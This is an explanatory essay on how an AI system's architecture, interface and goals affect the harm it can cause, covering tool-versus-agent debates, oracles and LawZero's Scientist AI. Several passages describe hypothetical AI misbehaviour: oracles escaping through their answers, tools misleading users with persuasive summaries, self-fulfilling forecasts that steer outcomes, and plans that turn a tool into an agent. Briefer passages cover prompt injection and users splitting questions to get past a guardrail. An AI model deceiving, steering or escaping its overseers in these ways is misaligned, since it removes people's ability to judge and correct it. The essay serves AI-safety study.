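# How an AI system's architecture and interface affect the harm it can cause

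## Four kinds of AI system and how their outputs reach the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that works out from its input what output to produce. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) sort these outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The same output can fall into two of these categories, depending on how people use it. For example, a hiring program's choice of candidate is a recommendation if a recruiter considers it first, but a decision if other software applies it automatically.

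Game-playing programs, classifiers, recommenders and language models differ in their architecture and output interface. A system's architecture is its model (the part that learns from data), its training objective, and any search, memory or planning around the model. Its output interface is the form its results take, such as a move, a label, a ranked list, text or a command to other software. A language model with access to other software is a fifth case.

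AlphaZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was trained from random play, given only the rules. For each position, a neural network produces a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the final result. A search procedure then runs 800 simulated continuations and returns better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the rules give a score z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises a bad forecast, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small. The formula includes nothing about the world beyond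 the board. In Go the output is one of the board's 361 points or a pass, and ordinary code sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. Match software or a person at the board then places the stone.

A classifier assigns each case to one of a few categories. Developers usually train it on past cases that people have labelled, for instance as fraudulent or honest. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to assess requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. The classifier assesses each request's fraud risk before DWP pays any money, according to the public record of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. High-risk requests go to an employee, who decides whether to approve them, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In other systems, software acts on the classifier's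 output. The payments company Stripe assigns each payment a risk level, and its *Transaction risk prevention* explains that payments at the "elevated" level go through by default, though merchants on some plans can change a setting in their account to have a person review them.

A recommender picks a few items from many and ranks them, usually by predicting what the user will do with each. *DRanker* (2026) describes the model that orders titles on the Disney+ homepage. The model gives each candidate film or series an engagement score and an expected length of engagement. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the social network X's longer process through the code the company has published. The software gathers about 1,700 posts, models predict how the user will react to each one, filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or apparently unsafe, and a last stage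 mixes in advertisements. X scores each post by multiplying the probability of each reaction by a weight and adding up the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like in the 2023 version, so a 2% chance of a reply raised a post's score as much as a 54% chance of a like. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. The app then shows the list to the user, who decides whether to watch, reply or scroll past.

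A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. The model outputs text one token at a time. If it is a text-only model, only people read its output, which doesn't trigger any other software. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, worked this way. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call its environment "mediated" because it can change things outside the conversation only through a person who interprets the answer and acts on it. It can still have considerable influence if people rely on what they read.

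The fifth case is the same kind of model with tools. A tool is a function outside the model that it can call to read, compute or change something. The model still produces only tokens, but the surrounding software runs some of them as commands and feeds back the results. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides tools into three kinds: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which edit a file, send an email or steer a drone. Stein collected 177,436 public tools and estimated their use from downloads. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, and today the word mostly means a language model with tools.

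### The features that differ

The training objective is whatever the training procedure rewards or penalises. It differs from goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system picks outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) counts goal-directedness as one of three pillars of agency, alongside affordances and intelligence, and offers several test cases. A chess engine is goal-directed because its choices favour winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data is not goal-directed, but one whose builders give double weight to one class does have a preference. By that test, a fraud model whose builders treat a missed fraud as worse than a false alarm is already slightly goal-directed. A language model that only predicts text is not goal-directed, though further training or the software around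 it can easily make it so.

Breadth of knowledge is the number of subjects a model can draw on. A narrow system is trained for only one task or domain. AlphaZero is very narrow because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, even though it used the same learning method for all of them.

A broadly trained model can have a narrow output interface, as YouTube's recommender does. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) started from an ordinary pretrained language model and gave each video a short code that the model could handle like a word. They then trained it further on equal parts watch histories and material about the videos, such as titles and transcripts. At that stage the model could still write free text. Finally, they trained it to produce the code of the video a user would click on. In use, the model outputs codes, which software matches to videos in a collection of billions.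 The model has a chatbot's architecture and presumably some of its knowledge, but users see only a selection of videos.

Conversely, two very different architectures can share an interface. A chess program that searches with hand-written rules outputs moves, just as AlphaZero does, yet the European Commission excludes such programs from its definition of AI because they apply fixed rules and do not learn from data.

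An affordance is something a system can do because of how it is deployed, such as sending email. A system's action space is all the actions it can take in a given deployment. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a tool that runs code with the right access keys. Access can also be partial. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that read-only access stops a model from directly modifying a database but doesn't change the model itself. They add that identical models can therefore carry different risks, and that evaluators often need to assess the whole deployed system, including its memory, tools and login credentials.

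Affordances also interact, so two tools that each look fairly safe alone can be much less safe together. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. The agent can carry out those instructions only if it also has an action tool.

Autonomy is how far a system proceeds without a person approving its steps. It depends more on how the system is configured than on which tools it has. Stein notes that the voice assistants Alexa and Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while the coding agent Claude Code can take many steps from a single prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate several older systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and on what they call efficacy, the power to change surroundings that matter to people. AlphaGo (AlphaZero's predecessor) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet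 with tools both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo, which only plays a board game, scores 1 for efficacy, while Claude scores 3. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for efficacy and a Waymo driverless car scores 4.

Those efficacy scores combine a system's degree of control with the setting in which it has that control. For any given degree of control, a physical setting scores higher than a mediated one. This reflects an assumption that effects weaken when they pass through a human, which some people would dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores only as heuristics, and they do not rate a classifier or a recommender.

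Finally, scale of use is the number of people or cases the outputs reach. It depends on how the system is deployed and can't be determined by examining the model. The fairness assessment for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. YouTube's recommender serves billions of users.

### Range, severity and frequency

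People who argue about which systems are dangerous often confuse three quantities: range, severity and frequency. Range is how many kinds of harm a system can cause. Severity is how many people a harm affects, how deeply it affects them, and whether anyone can undo it. Frequency is how often harm occurs, per output or per year.

Suppose a benefit classifier wrongly held up 1% of 1.4 million requests a year, causing 14,000 late payments. These errors would be frequent, but the range of harm would be tiny because the classifier can only send requests for review. The severity would vary by household, since waiting a week for a few hundred pounds is an annoyance for some people and a crisis for others. A chatbot can cause a far wider range of harm, such as recommending a wrong dose, defaming someone or writing insecure code, even if almost all its answers are harmless. An agent with access to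 a bank account might go wrong very rarely but could empty the account when it does.

Two people could disagree about whether the chatbot or the classifier is more dangerous because they measure danger differently. One might count the different things a chatbot can get wrong, and the other the claimants waiting for money. Both can be right, and more evidence would not settle the disagreement.

Severity and frequency are also hard to separate when many errors share a cause. A badly chosen weight in a ranking formula affects every user on the same day, which could count as one very widespread harm or as many millions of slight ones. Counting it as one seems more useful, since one correction would end it. Stein raises a related worry that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in a widely used model would appear in all the agents that use it at once.

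### How much an output can carry

The systems' outputs differ greatly in size, which is usually measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, and a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits. A yes/no label therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a Go move, chosen from 362 options, at most about 8.5 bits. An ordered list of 10 items chosen from 1,000 carries up to about 100 bits, because there are 1,000 × 999 × … × 991, or nearly 10³⁰, possible lists. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits per token, or about 8,300 bits.

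These figures are upper limits. Most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, and a trained model gives nearly all of its probability to a small fraction of them, so a real answer carries much less information. Still, the upper limit for text is almost a thousand times that for a Go move.

The number of bits a system outputs is a poor measure of the harm it can cause. A one-bit output can cancel a visa, while an 8,300-bit chatbot answer may be a soup recipe. One-bit labels for all 1.4 million benefit advances would total only about as many bits as 170 chatbot answers. The bit count also doesn't distinguish a text-only model from one with tools. It is the same for a 500-token output whether a person reads it or a computer runs it, although many people worry about exactly that difference.

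The number of bits in a single output limits the range of outcomes it can lead to. A yes/no label can lead to only two outcomes, however much the model behind it has learned. How severe those outcomes are depends on what someone has set the label to trigger. The limit on range loosens over many cases, because the labels given to a million people together form a very large output, which can single out an age group or a nationality.

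Whether people can reverse an effect bears more directly on severity, and it varies a lot among the five cases:

| System | Training objective | Output | Who or what acts on it | Can the effect be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing program | Win games against itself | One legal move | Match software or a person at the board | Yes, by starting a new game |
| Classifier | Match the labels on past cases | A label or a risk score | An official, or software that applies a rule | Often, but the delay or lost income may remain |
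| Recommender | Predict clicks, replies or viewing time | A ranked list | The app shows it; the user watches or responds | The list changes easily; time spent and views formed do not |
| Text-only language model | Predict the next token, then follow instructions | Text | A reader who chooses what to do with it | Easily before the reader acts; afterwards it depends on the act |
| Language model with tools | The same, often with training on multi-step tasks | Text, some of it commands | Software, sometimes after a person approves | A file edit with a backup, yes; a sent email or a payment, often not |

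The same trained model can move from one row of this table to another, which may change the worst harm it can cause. People disagree about whether that worst case depends on the limits on the system's actions, the system's capability and goals, or the institutions that deploy it and act on its outputs.

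## The case that limiting what a system can do limits its harm

A program that can't make payments can't empty a bank account, however capable it is. People who think a system's potential for harm depends on what it is able to do apply the same reasoning to AI in general. They argue that if developers keep a powerful model from acting directly on the world, people can use its knowledge and still control what happens. Some go further and propose removing the model's goals, because its answers alone might give it too much influence.

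### Tools, agents and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument in 2012. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it from his critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given existing data D. A tool then displays A to the user, with its likely effects and some good alternatives, while an agent executes A. (By "tool" he meant a whole AI system, rather than a function that a language model calls.)

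Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust or ignore. He saw no reason for such a program to trick the driver, because it only reports scores and doesn't try to raise them. He noted that nearly all software separates calculating from executing, so programmers could probably leave out the executing step in a very powerful AI too. If the program needed more data, it could display a request and let a person decide.

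*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle, a similar idea, as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky thought that people who discussed oracles usually pictured an agent locked in a box, with goals that its answers might serve, whereas his tool had no goals.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) ask whether limiting an oracle's output could keep people safe even under pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping earns it the highest reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead to its escape. An unrestricted oracle would then give that answer. One of their remedies is a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no.

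But safe answers can become unsafe when combined. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the two halves might form a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

Armstrong also replied to Karnofsky directly in *Tools versus agents*. In his example, a powerful program's best plan for preventing suffering might be to fund one laboratory, run a certain algorithm and email a politician. Few users could tell where that would lead, so they would depend on the program's own summary. If the program favoured summaries that people approve of, it might describe a terrible plan as a cure. Armstrong conceded that a tool has one advantage over an agent. An agent could kill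 people one by one, but people following a tool's plan would notice the first deaths and stop. A tool's plan would still be dangerous if nobody wanted to stop it until it was too late.

How serious this is depends on what the program scores. It could score what would happen if people carried out a plan, and then a persuasive description wouldn't raise the score. But if it scores what would happen once it displayed the plan, persuasion helps. Karnofsky seems to have had the first kind of program in mind and Armstrong the second. Both kinds only put text on a screen, so they look the same from outside.

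A practical advantage of limiting outputs is that outsiders can check the limit. A blogger named Steve argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that auditors might be able to verify a rule that general AI systems may only "output pixels onto a screen", whereas a rule allowing agents with a sufficiently low impact would be much vaguer. He was replying to the writer Gwern Branwen, who expected economic pressure to favour agents. The post assumes that someone has already built an honest oracle, and Steve added in 2022 that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. His point about auditing still seems right to the extent that inspectors can examine a system's connections more easily than its goals.

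### Three pillars of agency

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, treated Karnofsky's distinction as a matter of degree. In their account, a system is agentic to the extent that it combines affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Affordances vary widely between systems. All a scale can do is show how much something weighs. A robot built for chess can pick up and place the pieces, while a language model connected to the internet can email people, look things up in databases and run programs. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has this property, while a classifier that only matches its data does not. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

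Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the risk. Even a very intelligent, goal-directed system can't affect the world without affordances, and a very intelligent system with many affordances has no reason to use them toward any particular end if it isn't goal-directed.

This argument is convincing for harms that a system has to steer towards, but less so for mistakes. A classifier with no goals can wrongly stop thousands of payments if software acts on its labels, and a crude script with the right password can delete a database. Of the three changes, only removing affordances also protects against such errors.

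*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world without a person in between. The other two are goal-directedness and long-term planning. Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another or predicting far ahead.

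Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, and writes up the results. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers matter. Factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't consider them agentic because the robots act only inside the factory and affect only the product. Such a robot can still injure a worker who steps too close, but the range of harm it can cause is small.

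Of the four features, only directness of impact depends mainly on the output interface. The other three depend largely on how developers design and train the system. Chan and colleagues offer a way to anticipate harm but don't measure how much each feature adds to it. Still, their list suggests that limiting a system's outputs addresses only part of what makes it agentic.

### How the Scientist AI would work

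In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would be highly intelligent but have no goals and few ways to act on the world. They want it to help with research and to serve as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI agents propose. LawZero is now developing it.

In the Scientist AI's training data, software would record direct measurements, the results of executed code and mathematical proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said, with the source and date. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and the model would have to estimate whether that is true. The model would learn to explain why people wrote what they did, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including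 text that expresses their goals.

Developers would then train an estimator, also called the Predictor, on this data. It takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the estimator returns 0.05. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with a broad set of assumptions and updating them on all the data.

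A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator estimates how likely each one is. Misleading arguments from the generator pose little danger as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a mathematician checking a proof from someone they don't trust.

Training never rewards the estimator for what happens after it makes a prediction. The dataset is fixed, and developers can't choose between two versions by comparing how they performed after release. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. The estimator can still learn to predict the consequences of its answers, but training doesn't push it toward answers that have particular consequences.

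Finally, ordinary code releases or withholds each answer. LawZero imagines a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator gives a probability of 55%. The code then uses the estimator to calculate how likely harm would be if the user saw that figure, and how likely if the user saw nothing. Releasing the figure has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the code withholds it.

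### What LawZero has proved

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail, using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than the designers allow. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the most by which training multiplies that share in any band. At every step of training,

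probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because it assumes that C exists and then averages over the bands. The argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that they are, but nobody can calculate either number directly.

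They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Suppose the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

That number is so large almost entirely because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors in trained models often share a cause. If a predictor consistently underestimated the danger of flattery, it could miss all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of such predictors might be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but R remains very uncertain. They suggest searching for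 dangerous predictors within a band, which could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

The paper argues that C should be small because consequence invariance removes any direct reward for being dangerous. The wider safety case also assumes that nobody has chosen the training data to cause harm, and that the guardrail would work well enough if the predictor were ideal. The paper gives requirements for sorting facts from claims but no finished method.

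Even if all this holds, the result covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent. A programmer could ask it how likely each of several actions is to achieve a goal, then have other software carry out the best one, which is how Karnofsky's agent works. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is itself researching agentic extensions. The safety of such a system would depend on the surrounding code and what it allows, so limits on actions are still needed even if the model has no goals of its own.

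### Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle that can only make predictions may still have an incentive to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction come true.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is (F − o)², where o is the forecast probability and F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with probability p, the best forecast is p and the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance and 0.09 at a 90% chance. If announcing 90% would raise the real chance from 50% to 90%, the forecaster can lower its average penalty by announcing it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a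 lot of freedom in phrasing its answers may choose a phrasing that makes its answer come true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a remedy on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their setup, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the network publishes a forecast of 6. The only forecast that comes true once published is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Rewarding the network for accurate published forecasts would push its forecast for this company towards 10.5.

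One proposed safeguard is a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for the accuracy of answers that nobody sees. Occasionally the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how accurate it was. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. In an experiment, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published forecasts did not, because the network kept predicting 6 for a company that earned 7.8 after the forecast was published.

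This is a drawback for an investor, but the counterfactual answer is often the useful one for warning of a future disaster, because people who want to prevent it need to know what will happen if nobody acts. The method also works only if someone can measure the outcome while the answer stays hidden. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works can learn from a hidden answer only if doctors try the treatment anyway.

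Fornasiere and colleagues adapt this approach. They would ask the estimator how likely an event would be if the estimator announced a probability of 10%, 20% and so on, then look for an announced probability that matches the resulting answer. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be right. Suppose savers withdraw their money when they hear that a bank will probably fail. Forecasts of a 5% and a 90% chance of failure could then both be right, and the choice between them could decide whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the surrounding code, which would follow explicit, audited rules such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. That seems better than leaving it to a hidden goal, but it gives whoever writes the rules some influence over the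 outcome.

They also show how much consequence invariance can prevent in a simple case. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor announces a chance of moving up that is between 25% and 75%, that becomes the real chance. The predictor could steer the number towards 5 by announcing 75% whenever it is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above, and all of these predictions would be accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this, because it has to treat up and down symmetrically and would therefore steer just as strongly towards −5 when the number is below 0. It could still steer the number towards 0.

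### Misuse by people

Limits on a system's actions don't limit what its users do. Karnofsky's tool shows how best to maximise whatever quantity the user chooses, which could be the number of people poisoned. Making the system honest doesn't prevent this, since reliable probabilities are useful to a poisoner too. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, prompt injection and other hostile inputs from their proof.

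LawZero therefore relies on further restrictions. Fornasiere and colleagues say access to the Scientist AI will need regulation, but are optimistic about a restricted public version. Users could ask only about facts, not about what a person would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. Another copy of the system would block questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

Someone still has to define harm for that second copy. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition without loopholes a powerful system could exploit would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for a guardrail, because training never rewards the predictor for getting around it. But a human user may want to get around it, perhaps by splitting a dangerous question into several that look harmless. Bengio and colleagues recognise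 that many acceptable answers could add up to a large risk, and leave developers to check this for each use.

The guardrail is also designed as if withholding an answer were the safe choice. If a doctor asks about the same toxin while treating a poisoned patient, refusing to answer could do more harm than answering.

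## The case that capability and goals matter more than the output channel

Limiting a system to giving answers protects people only if they can judge the answers or do without them. Many people who work on AI safety doubt that people will remain able to do either. In their view, a system that plans better than people is dangerous even if it only gives advice, because advice is useful only if someone follows it. They add that companies have strong reasons to turn advisory systems into agents, and that a good advisory system might recommend doing so.

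### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to score every possible action, but Yudkowsky objected that no program can do that. A program has to search selectively, so the plan it reports depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's cube to illustrate how much a good search can involve. Researchers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new algorithms to do it. A planner that outperformed humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. He therefore expected a powerful tool and a powerful agent to be much more alike inside than outside, and to need the same safety expertise.

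Explaining the plan is also hard. In one of his examples, the program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer, and nobody can verify how the protein will fold. (Software now predicts folding well, but a biologist who relies on it is trusting another program.) Telling the program to prefer plans that users understand doesn't solve this, because programmers still have to decide what counts as a good explanation. If they score explanations only by the outcome, a useful lie may score best. Scoring only the accuracy of users' resulting beliefs would reward a bleak forecast that comes true because people believed it.

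The argument holds only if the best plans are hard to check, people follow them anyway, and the program's scoring differs from what users want in some way that matters. If it is right, then as programs improve, users will be able to judge fewer plans unaided but will act on more of them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points to an early sign of this. The people who rated answers from OpenAI's language models during training easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong, or that went beyond what they knew.

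However, a plan can be much easier to check than to find. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's cube by making the moves, and doctors can test a drug without understanding how a program discovered it. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for plans whose effects appear late or can't be undone, such as releasing an engineered organism.

The premise about scoring also looks weaker than it did in 2012. Writers used to imagine a machine that, when told to fill a cauldron, floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, several commenters observed that ChatGPT doesn't take instructions so literally, because it has learned from human text what people usually mean. Another replied that this wouldn't matter if someone trained a system to plan extremely well for one simple goal.

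### Competition between tools and agents

Gwern argues that even a safe tool would lose out to agents, partly because waiting for people is slow. Suppose a job takes 10 hours, including one hour for a person to approve the result. Dropping the approval would save only 10% of the time. But if software cuts the other nine hours to six minutes, the job takes 1.1 hours, and dropping the approval would make it 11 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if human review takes a share h of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast.

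People working with an AI system can also make its results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Humans now contribute less, mostly by preparing openings.

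This argument assumes that human review is slow or poor compared with the machine, and that customers care more about speed and price than about keeping control. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow the change. If the argument is right, we should expect companies to drop approval steps as their systems improve, starting where competitors move fast. The growth in action tools that Stein measured fits this prediction, although action tools can still require approval. In a 2019 report that Gwern links to, Eric Drexler expected narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agents.

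Even if Gwern is right, limits on outputs may still work while they are in place. The argument implies that companies have a reason to remove the limits, but a law that applied to all competitors could take that reason away.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also thinks that agents will be better at pure thinking. His short proof is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever actions help. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when actions don't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by experimenting. He concedes that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

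Choosing what to learn from can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which a material breaks, to within 0.001. If someone picks the test points at random, the program needs about 1,000 tests. If it chooses each point itself, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time and finish in about 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to log₂(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed. Real problems are rarely this simple, but AlphaGo shows a similar advantage. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

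Many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing, happen inside the system, so a text-only model can make them without affecting anything outside it. Only the search for new data requires access to the world. Gwern's argument therefore counts more against training on a fixed dataset, as LawZero plans to do, than against a narrow output interface.

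Gwern's examples from Google show more directly how goals can matter when the interface stays the same. YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of what it tries. Both output recommended videos, but the lead researcher said the new one could "lead the users toward a different state", and called it YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years. Gwern also argues that Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, may be a "secret agent". He assumes that Google constantly experiments on users to increase their use of it, and drivers who follow its routes change the traffic it then measures.

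In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubted that most of a system's intelligence comes from acting. Just as a forklift lets an ordinary person carry more than a champion weightlifter can, a language model could lend its intelligence to anyone. Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind such models goes into pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict existing text. He argued that trillions of training steps would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. He accepted that people would build agents, but saw each one as a huge predictor with a thin layer on top.

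The 99.9% figure is out of date for some models. The software company Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that more computation went into the later training of its coding model than went into pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning accounted for 85% of the computation. But a large share of the computation doesn't necessarily produce a large share of the ability. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining also led to better results from reinforcement learning.

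Researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by testing models before and after reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model answered correctly only after this training. Before the training, the model solved 23.5% of them on average in a single random try, but it solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries. The training mainly made existing solutions more reliable. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

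That seems too strong. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models, which then solved more problems than before, even when allowed 32 tries. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained small models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the models mostly became more likely to play good moves they already preferred. On hard ones, they sometimes found correct moves they had almost never played before, though the training also reinforced some wrong moves. Models that had learned to predict human games better generally ended up stronger, as Barak would expect. But as the total training budget for one model grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%, which supports Gwern's view.

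*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. A model may be able to do every step of a task but never put the steps together. If it never finds a complete solution, it gets no reward and learns nothing from reinforcement learning. In Qu's experiments, reinforcement learning produced large gains after a modest amount of training on combined steps. On this evidence, static data supplies most of the components, and reinforcement learning can turn them into abilities that the model didn't reliably have.

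Even if Barak's view were entirely right, text-only models would not necessarily be safe. If most of the intelligence is already in the predictor, turning it into an agent takes little extra work. A commenter on his post made this point, citing AutoGPT, an early program for running a language model as an agent.

### When the best plan is to use the tool as an agent

Armstrong had warned that a tool's summary of its plan could mislead people. In *Tools want to become agents*, he argues that the plan itself may be to make the tool an agent. If someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than any person available. For almost any goal, the best plan could then be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it.

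The plan wouldn't have to state this openly. It could have someone copy the software into an agent, or lead people to consult the AI constantly and always take its advice. Despite Armstrong's title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. A manager who asks for the cheapest way to process invoices may get the sensible answer that the software should process them itself.

A plan to create an agent scores highest only if the tool has an accurate picture of its own abilities, an agent would do better than people following instructions, and the scoring doesn't exclude such plans. One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still contain an agent. Armstrong conceded that his example was a toy case and that the real question was how far it generalises.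 A user who sees the plan can refuse it, so the danger is greater if the shift to an agent is gradual or buried in a long list of steps.

If Armstrong is right, models should often recommend AI when people ask for plans, and more capable models should do so more often. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) partly test this in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They used 100 prompts to ask 11 models without tools for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the models' five-item lists and usually came first when it did. In another test, replacing a job's title with a matching AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more.

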